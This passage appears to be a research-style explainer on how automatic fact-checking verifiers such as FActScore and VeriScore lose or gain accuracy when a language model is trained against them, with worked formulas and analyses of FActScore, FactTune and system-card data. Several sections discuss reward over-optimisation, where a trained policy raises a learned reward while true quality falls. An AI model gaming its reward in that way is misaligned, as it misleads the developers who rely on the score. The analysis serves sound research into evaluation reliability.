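# How a claim verifier's accuracy changes when a language model is trained against it

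## Claim verifiers as training rewards, and what it means for their accuracy to drift

A claim verifier is an automatic fact-checker for text written by a language model. It splits an answer into short factual statements, gathers evidence on each one, and marks each as supported or not supported. Researchers first built such systems to score finished models. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid people about $4 per text to check biographies that commercial models had written, then automated the checking to score thousands more. Developers have since used verifiers in training, where the model writes answers, the verifier scores them, and the scores serve as rewards that make similar high-scoring answers more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two such rewards. One rises with the verifier's factuality score, and the other depends on whether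 retrieved documents contradict the answer.

Training a model against a verifier changes the text that the verifier has to judge. The model in training, called the policy, writes differently after a thousand updates than it did at the start. A verifier that made few mistakes on answers from the base model, which is the model before this training, may make more or fewer mistakes on the policy's later answers. This change in error rates is called verifier drift, and it happens because the text changes while the verifier stays the same. Drift matters for both training and evaluation because developers often use the same kind of verifier to steer the training and to show that it worked.

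### One answer, from prompt to reward

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a typical verifier, built for long answers on many subjects. Suppose the prompt is "Why do some freight trains have engines in the middle?" and the policy replies with a short paragraph.

A language model first reads the reply one sentence at a time and extracts the claims. It also sees the question and a few neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "they" with "the mid-train locomotives" and make each claim understandable on its own. The instructions exclude opinions, advice and hypotheticals. Each claim is small. In the worked example in VeriScore's prompt, one sentence about the roots of the sweet potato yields five claims: that the roots are large, starchy, sweet-tasting and tuberous, and that people use them as a root vegetable.

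The system then sends each claim to Google as a search query and collects up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet of text. A second language model compares the claim with those results and labels it "supported" if they back every part of it, and "not supported" otherwise. In a study by Song and colleagues, human annotators judged 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. A "not supported" label therefore nearly always means that the search found too little evidence, rather than evidence against the claim.

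For the reply about trains, the outcome might look like this:

| Claim | In fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extra locomotives along a long train help distribute the pulling force more evenly | True | Not supported |
| The driver in front can control the mid-train engines by radio | True | Supported |
| Mid-train engines reduce the strain on the front couplings | True | Supported |
| Railways first put engines in the middle of trains in the 1990s | False | Supported |
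| Standard-gauge track is 1,435 mm wide | True | Supported |

The first row is a real case from Song and colleagues. A search result included the explanation that placing "DPUs" (distributed power units) throughout a train distributes power more evenly, but the verifier did not connect the abbreviation with locomotives. The other rows are invented. In the fourth, the snippet is about railways expanding the practice in the 1990s, and the verifier mistakes the expansion for the start of the practice.

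The verifier passes four of five claims, which gives an estimated factual precision of 80%. The true precision is also 80%, but the verifier passed one false claim and rejected one true claim, and these two errors cancel in the average. The estimate can therefore be correct even when some of the individual verdicts are wrong.

VeriScore's published metric also accounts for length. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and K is the median number of claims that models produce for that type of prompt. K was 21 for the everyday "explain it simply" questions in the VeriScore tests, so this five-claim reply would have a recall of 4/21 and a combined score of about 0.31. Training recipes differ in which of these parts they reward. From here on, the reward is only the share of claims that the verifier supports.

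### How the score changes the policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is an online method, which means that the policy learns from answers it has just written. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's advantage. If four replies to the train question score 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the average is 65% and their advantages are +15, +5, −5 and −15 points. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores.) The update then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, within limits that stop the policy from moving too far in one step. Usually there is also a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the base model's. The advantage applies to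 the whole answer, regardless of which claims earned it, so the false sentence about the 1990s becomes more likely along with the true ones around it. At the next step, the updated policy writes new answers for the verifier to score.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, began as an offline method. Before training starts, developers sample answers and use the verifier's scores to sort them into pairs, one preferred and one rejected. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises −log σ(β[log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]), where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the policy must stay to the reference. If the base model supplied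 all the answers, the verifier scores only those answers for training, so its mistakes enter as a fixed set of wrongly ordered pairs. Drift can still appear when developers use the verifier to measure how much the finished policy improved.

DPO can also be run online. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran it with fresh answers at every step as well as offline. On a set of mathematics problems, offline DPO took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 47.4% to 53.7% correct, while online DPO and GRPO both reached about 58%. These gains make online training attractive, but it also keeps changing the text that the verifier scores. How exposed a verifier is to this change depends on whose text it scores, which the loss function only partly determines.

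### Two kinds of error, and two ways to count them

A false support is a verdict of "supported" on a false claim, and the false-support rate, s, is the share of all false claims that receive this verdict. A false refute is a verdict of "not supported" on a true claim, and the false-refute rate, r, is the share of all true claims that receive it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call these the false-positive and false-negative rates in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers in training.

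People who read a verified answer usually care instead about the false share of accepted claims, meaning the percentage of them that are false. In the train reply, the verifier accepted the only false claim, so s is 100%. It rejected one of the four true claims, so r is 25%. One of the four claims it accepted is false, so the false share is 25%.

Write p for true precision, the share of claims that are true, and q for the precision that the verifier reports. Accepted claims are either true ones that it did not wrongly refuse or false ones that it wrongly let through, which gives

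q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s.

The false share of accepted claims is the second term divided by the total, (1 − p)s / q. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same identity for models that grade answers, and they trace the matching correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. They also show that the reported figure is too high when p is below s/(r + s) and too low when p is above it. With s at 20% and r at 10%, the crossing point is 66.7%, so this verifier would overrate a model with a lower p and underrate one with a higher p, without any change in its own behaviour.

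We can also write the identity as q = s + (1 − r − s)p. When r and s are the same for every answer in a GRPO group, subtracting the group's average removes the leading s and leaves the true difference between answers, shrunk by the factor 1 − r − s. A more serious problem arises when some false claims pass more easily than others, because the comparison then favours the answers that contain them.

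### A better policy can hide a worse verifier

The table compares a hypothetical starting point with three possible outcomes of training. At the start, 45% of the base model's claims are true, and the verifier has s = 20% and r = 10%. "Correct verdicts" is the share of all claims, true and false, that the verifier labels correctly.

| Case | True precision p | False-support rate s | Reported precision q | False share of accepted claims | Correct verdicts |
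|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 20% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 84.5% |
| Policy improves, no drift | 80% | 20% | 76.0% | 5.3% | 88.0% |
| Policy improves, s triples | 80% | 60% | 84.0% | 14.3% | 80.0% |
| Policy does not improve, s triples | 45% | 60% | 73.5% | 44.9% | 62.5% |

In the second row, the false share of accepted claims falls to a quarter of its old value because there are fewer errors to catch. The verifier catches the same fraction of errors as before.

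The third row shows why two measures are needed. The verifier now misses most false claims, yet only 14.3% of the claims it accepts are false, less than at the start. Anyone who audited only accepted claims at both points would conclude that the verifier had become more reliable. Overall accuracy gives little warning either, since it falls by only 4.5 points while the false-support rate triples. The false share indicates how far a reader can trust an accepted claim. The false-support rate matters for the next round of training, because it affects how much the model gains from being accurate. Replacing a false claim with a true one used to raise the expected number of supported claims by 0.7 (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) and now raises it by 0.3, so the incentive to be accurate has fallen by more than half.

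The usual statistical correction also doesn't help if it relies on old error rates. Solving the identity for p gives (q − s)/(1 − r − s), the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the third row's reported 84% and the original s of 20%, this formula gives an estimate of 91.4%. The true precision is 80%, so the corrected score is further off than the raw one.

The false-support rate is an average over all the false claims in a text, so it can rise even if the verifier treats each claim as before. Suppose 100 claims from the base model include 40 plain errors, which the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and 15 subtle ones, which it accepts 60% of the time. It accepts 2 + 9 = 11 of these 55 false claims, or 20%. If training removes only the plain errors, the rate climbs to 60% while the number of accepted errors drops from 11 to 9. This still counts as drift, because the validated 20% no longer describes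 the text, but readers are better off. A rise in the false-support rate therefore does not by itself show that the policy has learned to fool the verifier.

### What drift does not include

In the last row of the train example, the verifier correctly marks the claim about the track's width as supported, but the claim does not answer the question. The reward credits any true statement, so even a perfect verifier would credit such filler. Gupta and Joshi likewise distinguish verifier error from what they call specification error, and they note that a better judge fixes only verifier error. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered filler when they trained a model with VeriScore as its live reward, and more accurate verdicts would not have removed it.

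Human annotators can handle irrelevant facts with a separate label. In the study by Min and colleagues, annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant instead of supported or not supported. They often used this label for PerplexityAI, a search-based system that tended to copy search results whether or not they fitted the prompt. Irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator of the score, so padding lowered it. A pipeline that checks only whether the evidence supports a claim doesn't have this penalty.

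Drift is a change in s or r. A change in the number of false claims is not drift either, because it changes q and the false share of accepted claims, as the second row of the table shows, but not s or r. A rising score during training is compatible with all of these changes at once. To separate them, people have to check the truth and relevance of claims from before and after training, including claims the verifier rejected.

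### Why the published accuracy belongs to earlier text

Developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy before anyone trains a model against it. They label a sample of whatever model text is at hand and publish how often the verifier agrees with the labels, and other groups later adopt the verifier as a reward. Min and colleagues used biographies from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Song and colleagues used their 320 claims, which came from ordinary model responses to several kinds of prompt, and noted that the developers of SAFE, an earlier search-based verifier, had evaluated it only on the FActScore biographies. Measuring accuracy again on outputs from late in training means paying for more human labelling. Chen and colleagues cite the estimate of $4 per response as the reason their study has no human validation, and they acknowledge a risk that training against one verifier fits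 the model to that verifier's quirks.

The original figures also measure how accurately a verifier judges whether given evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. The VeriScore annotators judged claims against retrieved search results. The best F1 score for the automatic verdicts, 0.84 where 1 would be perfect agreement, therefore shows how closely a model's reading of that evidence matches a person's. If a misleading snippet leads the model and the annotator to the same wrong verdict, the model's verdict counts as correct. To find false claims that the verifier marked as supported, checkers have to look beyond the evidence it retrieved.

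Even a flawless validation set of base-model text covers only what the base model tends to write. Its false claims might be mostly wrong dates and invented awards. A policy trained to score well may give fewer specifics, choose other subjects or make longer lists, and its remaining mistakes may be kinds that rarely appear in the validation set. The general worry predates claim verifiers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) adds that such over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled data from the region the policy is exploring.

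Those warnings concern models that predict human approval. A claim verifier uses outside evidence, which should make it harder to exploit, but few have tested how much harder. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in their survey came from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and list measuring them during training as an open problem.

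A low error rate before training is only weak evidence that a verifier will work well as a reward. In a controlled experiment with numerical answers, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared a checker that wrongly accepted answers within a band on both sides of the correct value with one that accepted only one side of that band. The second checker made fewer errors on the untrained model's answers, but training against it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model consistently towards overestimation or underestimation.

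There is also direct evidence that a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model grade two others' answers to the same set of biology questions. Measured by 1 − r − s, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The judge was grading exam answers rather than single claims. Neither model had trained against it, so the gap did not come from optimisation pressure.

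## The same verifier on text from different models

Fiedler's judge graded whole exam answers. The original validation of FActScore allows a similar comparison for single claims, because people and automatic verifiers judged the same biographies, which three systems had written. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web first. FActScore was new and nobody had yet trained a model against it (the FactTune study later did), so any difference in its accuracy between the three systems comes from the text alone.

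### How people labelled the biographies

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people from Wikidata, spread evenly across levels of fame and regions of the world, and asked each system for a biography of each person. They removed refusals, which made up 14% of ChatGPT's replies, 9% of PerplexityAI's and almost none of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT then split the remaining texts into short facts, and annotators corrected the splits.

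A second group, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Each task contained all three systems' biographies of one person, so the same checker judged them all. InstructGPT's biographies averaged 26 facts, ChatGPT's 35 and PerplexityAI's 41.

Two people independently checked a tenth of the tasks. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's, so even the human reference is less certain for some models than for others. Most disagreements were over debatable facts, such as whether Gerhard Fischer, who commercialised the metal detector but did not invent it, counts as an inventor.

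### Seven estimators, three authors

The automatic verifiers differ in how they decide whether a fact is supported. In the simplest method, a language model judges the fact from memory. In the retrieval method, the model first receives five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A third method, which Min and colleagues call nonparametric probability, hides each word of the fact in turn and calculates how well a reference corpus predicts it. A combined method accepts a fact only if both the retrieval method and nonparametric probability accept it. The judging model was either ChatGPT or a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

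The table gives the factual precision that each version reported, with its error against the human figure in brackets.

| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human checkers** | **42.5** | **58.3** | **71.5** | |
| Llama, from memory | 49.6 (+7.1) | 50.5 (−7.8) | 36.8 (−34.7) | No |
| Word prediction alone | 57.3 (+14.8) | 72.0 (+13.7) | 72.9 (+1.4) | Yes |
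| Llama, retrieval | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) | No |
| Llama, combined | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) | Yes |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1 (+39.6) | 90.1 (+31.8) | 74.8 (+3.3) | No |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) | Yes |
| ChatGPT, combined | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) | Yes |

With retrieval, the Llama judge estimated PerplexityAI's accuracy almost exactly but overestimated ChatGPT's by 17 points. The combined Llama version was nearly exact for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which wrote without search, but underestimated PerplexityAI, which used search, by 10 points. Without retrieval, the Llama judge overestimated InstructGPT's accuracy and underestimated that of the other two systems.

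Min and colleagues claim an error below 2%, but no estimator in the table achieves this for all three models. The figure holds only if one picks the best estimator for each model, which requires human labels for that model's text. For any new model, they recommend running two versions of the estimator and reporting how well the results correlate.

The identity from the previous section, q = s + (1 − r − s)p, gives a rough test of whether a verifier's error rates stayed fixed across the three authors. If s and r were the same for all three, each extra point of true precision would add the same amount to the reported precision, and never more than one point. From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, true precision rises by 15.8 points and the precision reported by the combined Llama version rises by 17.6, or 1.1 per point. From ChatGPT to PerplexityAI, true precision rises by 13.2 points but reported precision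 rises by only 2.9, or 0.2 per point. For the ChatGPT judge with retrieval, the corresponding gains are 1.1 and 0.5 per point. Sampling noise might explain a gain slightly above 1, but hardly a fall of this size, so at least one of the two error rates must have changed with the author. Some of the change may reflect irrelevant facts, since only the human checkers could mark facts as irrelevant.

One cause is that the judge can make the same wrong guess as the model that wrote the text. The Llama judge accepted the false claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" because of the name, even though it had retrieved passages to check. The word-prediction method rejected the claim because a passage described Oboh as a Canadian architect. Models that write from memory probably make many errors of this type, which would explain why the extra filter helped with InstructGPT and ChatGPT. PerplexityAI copied from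 search results and probably made fewer such guesses, so the filter mostly added rejections of true claims.

Some of PerplexityAI's errors were also hard to catch from a few passages. Min and colleagues sampled 30 of its unsupported facts and found seven that a reader could identify only by reading the whole page, such as a film role that the page would have mentioned if it were real.

### Why the order can be right when the verdicts are wrong

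Four of the seven estimators ranked the three systems correctly, although each was off by at least 5 points on at least one system. The ranking stays correct as long as the errors don't outweigh the gaps between the models, and here the gaps were wide. The combined Llama version shrank the 13.2-point gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI to 2.9 points but kept them in the right order. Two checkpoints from the same training run may differ by only a few points, so errors of this size could reverse their order.

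Wrong verdicts can also cancel out, as they did in the train example. On ChatGPT's biographies, the combined Llama version's estimate was 0.4 points from the true precision, while the estimate from the ChatGPT judge with retrieval was 6.8 points off. But the ChatGPT judge was better at spotting individual unsupported facts. Its F1 score, which combines how many it catches with how often its rejections are right, was 80.2 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for the Llama version. Most of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which raised its precision estimate, while the Llama version made more mistakes in both directions.

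For training, the accuracy of individual verdicts matters more than how the verifier ranks finished models. Training compares the rewards for several answers to one prompt, each with perhaps 30 claims, so errors are less likely to cancel out than they are across 183 biographies.

The F1 scores also fell from model to model. For the ChatGPT judge with retrieval, they were 87.5 on InstructGPT, 80.2 on ChatGPT and 65.8 on PerplexityAI. At least part of this drop comes from there being fewer errors to find, which lowers F1 even if the verifier is equally skilled. The score for a dummy verifier that rejects everything implies that about 55% of InstructGPT's facts in this test were unsupported, but only 18% of PerplexityAI's. If a verifier accepted 20% of false claims (s) and rejected 10% of true ones (r) in both cases, this difference alone would lower its F1 from 85 to 71. Comparing a verifier's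 F1 before and after factuality training has the same problem, since successful training makes false claims rarer.

Min and colleagues then scored 6,500 biographies by twelve models and by people, and the results from their two best estimators had a correlation of 0.99. Nobody labelled these biographies by hand, so the correlation doesn't show whether either estimator was accurate. Two verifiers can also rank texts similarly but report different rates of unsupported claims. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, one verifier found 28.8% of claims unsupported and another found 11.0%, but both found the highest rate in finance.

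### How far this carries over to training

The FActScore comparison shows that an accuracy figure measured on one model's text can be badly wrong for another's. It cannot show how training a model against the verifier affects the verifier's accuracy, because InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI differ in training, access to search, answer length and how often they refuse, and any of these could change the error rates.

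A policy in a factuality run stays much closer to its base model than PerplexityAI is to InstructGPT, particularly under a KL penalty, so its text and the verifier's accuracy might both change less. But training pushes the policy's text towards whatever the verifier accepts, and PerplexityAI was not trained against FActScore. The difference in the verifier's accuracy between two unrelated models therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much its accuracy changes during training. Min and colleagues left the effect of "the distribution of model generation" on their estimator to future work.

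### Later validations mostly pool their authors

VeriScore's human check is less informative on this point because Song and colleagues report agreement for all 320 claims together, not separately for each model that wrote them. They do report results by label. The best verifier's F1 was 0.84 on supported claims, the same as its overall score, but 0.73 on unsupported ones. The overall score therefore reflects the verifier's better performance on supported claims, which matter least for false support.

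Their examples also suggest which changes in style might affect the verdicts. Facts in the FActScore biographies averaged 7 words, and claims from answers to "explain it simply" questions averaged 12. Long claims that link two events were hard to confirm from search snippets, even when each event was easy to confirm on its own. Among 80 claims by GPT-4o, the supported ones tended to read like an encyclopedia. A policy that moved towards short, encyclopedic statements could therefore get more "supported" verdicts without becoming more accurate, because the verifier would wrongly reject fewer of its true claims.

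Two studies from 2026 tested newer combinations of verifier and text. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* drew up to 10 claims per model for each scientific concept, 958 in all. VeriScore's labels matched those of human annotators on 69% of the claims, and the annotators agreed with each other on 72%. The annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's search snippets, which probably raised the agreement. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* used OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano to label 200 claims from the FActScore data. Its labels matched those of two graduate students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

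The model may still have been below the human ceiling, because the trained fact-checkers who first labelled the FActScore data agreed with each other on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which model wrote the text. Low agreement between two people may mean that the claims are hard, or that the people had too little time or training, so matching it is a weak test of a verifier. Neither pooled figure shows whether the verifier was equally accurate on each model's text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), whose audit of VeriScore is covered below, sampled 50 claims from each model variant.

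### What laboratories have checked on new models

A laboratory that releases a model can check its grader against human judgments of the new model's text, because it has the text, the grader and the money for human checkers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes such a check. The grader, a model with web access, extracted claims from answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and marked the factual errors. People then judged the extracted claims independently and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

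That may be right, but the inspection covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any false claim that both the grader and the person accepted. The agreement figure also fits poorly with the error rates in the accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The grader marked 4.5% of claims as incorrect for gpt-5-thinking, 12.7% for its predecessor o3, 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 12.9% for GPT-4o.

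The 25% disagreement between the grader and people is more likely to come from a sample with extra flagged claims, or from counting "unsure" answers as disagreement, than from people rejecting many claims that the grader passed. In a random sample of these claims, the grader would have flagged at most 13%, so at least 12 of the 25 percentage points would have to be claims that it passed and people rejected. People would then have reported about as many errors as the grader, or more. OpenAI doesn't report the sample size, how it chose the claims, or a separate figure for each model.

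The missing breakdown matters because OpenAI uses the grader to compare models. It reports that gpt-5-thinking has a 65% lower error rate than o3, which assumes that the grader is about equally good at catching both models' errors. If the grader instead missed 20% of o3's false claims and 60% of gpt-5-thinking's, and never flagged a true claim, the true error rates would be 15.9% for o3 and 11.3% for gpt-5-thinking, which is only 29% lower. Nothing in the card suggests a difference this large in the grader's accuracy, but a single agreement figure cannot rule it out.

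It is also unclear whether GPT-5 was trained against this grader. OpenAI states that it used scores for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, as a training reward, but does not say this about the factuality grader, so the 75% cannot be treated as a measurement of drift. The 75% also does not cover the different set-up OpenAI used for two public sets of prompts, in which o3 listed the claims and checked them with a browser. In that set-up, o3 graded its own answers as well as those of its successors.

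OpenAI's later system cards give less evidence of the grader's accuracy. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used a grader with web access on prompts that resembled production traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead report tests on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and the hallucination sections of both cards give no figure for agreement between people and the grader. OpenAI notes that the judge in a separate test for fabricated facts is "known to have lower precision". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

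The flagged conversations do bring in some human judgement, because one of the two measures is whether the new model repeats the specific error that a user reported. But users reported those errors in earlier models' answers. If a new model makes different kinds of mistakes, only the other measure, whether the answer contains any error at all, can capture them, and it depends on the grader noticing them.

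## FactTune: human fact-checkers before and after tuning

The models used in OpenAI's checks and the FActScore validation are not known to have been trained against the verifier in question. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied a small case of such training in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They trained a language model on FActScore's verdicts to produce FactTune-FS, and hired people to check the model's answers from before and after this training.

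### Training on stored answers

Tian and colleagues started with Llama-1-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They had it write short biographies of 355 well-known people and answer questions about 200 medical conditions, such as what the common symptoms of a stroke are. They chose only people and conditions with a Wikipedia page, because FActScore needs an article to check against, and set aside 59 people and 50 conditions for testing.

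For each training prompt, Llama wrote ten biographies or six medical answers. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims, and a second Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, judged whether Wikipedia supported each one. The answer's score was the share of its claims judged supported. Tian and colleagues then compared each pair of answers to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and discarded ties. Ten biographies give 45 pairs and six medical answers give 15, so the 296 people in the training set supplied up to 13,320 pairs and the 900 medical questions up to 13,500.

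Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate all the stored answers, accurate or not. This produced the base model in the comparison below. In the second, the model learned from the preference pairs through DPO. The verifier scored only text that Llama had written before either stage.

As with GRPO, training raised the probability of a preferred answer's false claims along with its true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) later changed the training so that the model learns only from the correct facts in preferred answers and the incorrect content in rejected ones.

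### What people and the verifier found

Tian and colleagues recruited evaluators through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and paid them about $16 to $18 an hour. Each evaluator received a prompt, an answer and the title of the Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the total facts and the incorrect facts in the answer. These counts gave the human accuracy figure.

| Task | Measured by | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain in points |
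|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

Human fact-checkers confirmed most of the improvement measured with FActScore. They found that tuning cut the share of wrong facts by 63% in biographies and 52% in medical answers, compared with 76% and 58% using FActScore.

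Tian and colleagues conclude that their models do not suffer from "extreme reward overoptimization", in which the score rises while real quality stagnates or falls. The human figures support this well. In a second check, GPT-4 counted the errors in answers from the base model, FactTune-FS and FactTune-MC on each task. FactTune-MC learned from Llama's own confidence in its claims instead of FActScore's verdicts. GPT-4's average error counts correlated closely with FActScore's.

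This second check is weaker than the first because it compares only six averages, and Tian and colleagues divided GPT-4's counts by the highest count in each task. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 and FActScore broadly agree on which models make more errors, but it provides little information about how many errors each misses. They might also miss the same errors.

Tian and colleagues also conclude more broadly that the gains are "not the result of exploitation of our evaluation protocol". The gains are clearly real, but the verifier could still be less accurate after tuning. Testing for that requires comparing the human and automatic figures more closely.

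### Could the verifier's error rates have stayed the same?

The calculations from here on are not in the paper by Tian and colleagues. They use the identity q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s, taking the human figure as the true precision p and FActScore's figure as the reported precision q.

On biographies, FActScore overestimated accuracy by 8.7 points before tuning and 7.5 points after. The gap should have shrunk much more, because tuning removed most of the false claims and left the verifier far fewer to wrongly accept.

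Suppose the verifier never rejected a true claim. Accepted false claims then account for the whole overestimate, and the false-support rate is (q − p)/(1 − p). This gives 8.7/41.8, or 21%, before tuning and 7.5/15.4, or 49%, after. If the verifier did reject some true claims, it must have accepted more false ones to reach the same score, so 21% and 49% are the lowest false-support rates that fit the averages.

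No single pair of error rates could produce both columns of the table. With r and s fixed, reported precision rises in a straight line as true precision rises. The line through the two biography results reaches 106.8% when every claim is true, so the verifier would have to accept more than 100% of true claims. The medical results fit even less well. Reported precision rose by 1.5 points for each point of true precision, when the maximum possible is one, and the line reaches 105.6% when every claim is true and −49% when none are.

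Taken at face value, then, the verifier became more lenient on both tasks. It accepted a larger share of false claims, rejected a smaller share of true ones, or both. The averages cannot show which, because very different combinations fit the biography results:

| Possible change (biographies) | False-support rate s | False-refute rate r |
|---|---|---|
| More false support, no true claims rejected | 21% → 49% | 0% → 0% |
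| More false support, some true claims rejected | 28% → 76% | 5% → 5% |
| Fewer false refutes only | 49% → 49% | 20% → 0% |
| Some of each | 30% → 60% | 7% → 2% |

The third row shows that the false-support rate could have been 49% both before and after tuning, if the verifier rejected a fifth of the base model's true claims and none of the tuned model's. The rise in the lower bound from 21% to 49% therefore does not prove that the rate itself rose.

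The medical results more likely reflect a fall in false refutes. FActScore underestimated accuracy there by 12.8 points before tuning and 3.2 after, so it must have rejected at least 19% of true claims before and at least 4% after. If the false-refute rate had stayed at 19%, the false-support rate would have had to rise from zero to 80%. A fall in false refutes is the simpler explanation, and less worrying, because it means the verifier recognised more of the true claims.

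### Plainer sentences

The change in writing style could plausibly have reduced false refutes. Tian and colleagues describe the tuned model's sentences as simpler, more direct and more objective, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling. GPT-4 rated them less conversational than the base model's for 77.5% of 40 questions, and for 65.6% of 32 samples when Llama-2 was the starting model.

Two sample biographies of the businessman Mukesh Ambani illustrate the change. The base model starts with his birth and parents, then covers his education and career. The tuned model opens with his titles and the size of his company, as an encyclopedia would, and gives his birth date near the end. If such encyclopedic claims are easier for FActScore to confirm, as Song and colleagues' examples suggested they are for VeriScore, tuning would have reduced FActScore's false refutes.

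The new style was less fluent, as judged by GPT-4 on 100 samples in the conference version of the paper (Tian et al., 2024). GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS more fluent than the base model on only 33% of the samples, but rated FactTune-MC more fluent on 75%. Both models were trained for factuality, so the loss of fluency probably came from something specific to the FActScore preferences.

The samples also suggest how false support could have risen. The base model's biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig makes plain errors, saying that she studied at the San Francisco Art Institute and was nominated for a Tony, a theatre award, for directing a film. FactTune-FS's version drops these errors but says she received an Oscar nomination as Best Actress for *Lady Bird*. She was nominated for writing and directing that film, and does not act in it. This error combines a real person, film and award in the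 wrong way, and passages about all three would be easy to mistake for support. One pair of samples can't show that such errors became more common, but if they did make up a larger share of the remaining errors, that alone would have raised the false-support rate.

### How reliable the human figures are

The argument for drift relies on small differences between human and automatic figures, but the human evaluators counted facts in their own way, so they and the verifier did not judge the same list of claims. When Min and colleagues had experts correct automatic lists of facts, the experts split 18% of the items and merged 34%. A person might count the sentence about Gerwig's nomination as one wrong fact. The verifier might receive it as two claims, that she had an Oscar nomination and that it was for Best Actress, and correctly accept the first. Its reported precision would then be higher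 than the person's figure even if all its verdicts were correct. If tuning changed how many facts each sentence contained, this gap would change too.

The human evaluators and FActScore also measured slightly different things. The evaluators counted incorrect facts, while FActScore counts claims that the article supports. A person may accept a claim that the article never mentions, but the verifier should reject it. In their main results for medical answers, Tian and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant to the question. If they scored the human-checked answers the same way, a true but irrelevant claim would have lowered FActScore's figure without changing the human one. The gap could then have narrowed simply because the tuned model made fewer irrelevant claims.

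If the evaluators mislabelled 10% of true facts and 10% of false ones, both before and after tuning, the true precision of the biographies would be 60.3% before and 93.3% after, instead of 58.2% and 84.6%. The correction is larger after tuning because there are more true facts to mislabel. With these corrected values, a verifier with a constant false-support rate of 21% and false-refute rate of 3% fits both biography figures, and the evidence for drift disappears. The medical results are different, because no constant rate of mislabelling in both directions makes them consistent with a fixed verifier.

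An error rate of 10% is plausible. Tian and colleagues report neither a qualification test nor how often two evaluators agreed, and even the trained fact-checkers in the FActScore study sometimes disagreed. Later studies found that people struggle with this kind of work:

- In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with doctoral-level expertise judged claims from long research reports in their own fields and got 60.8% right on hidden test claims.
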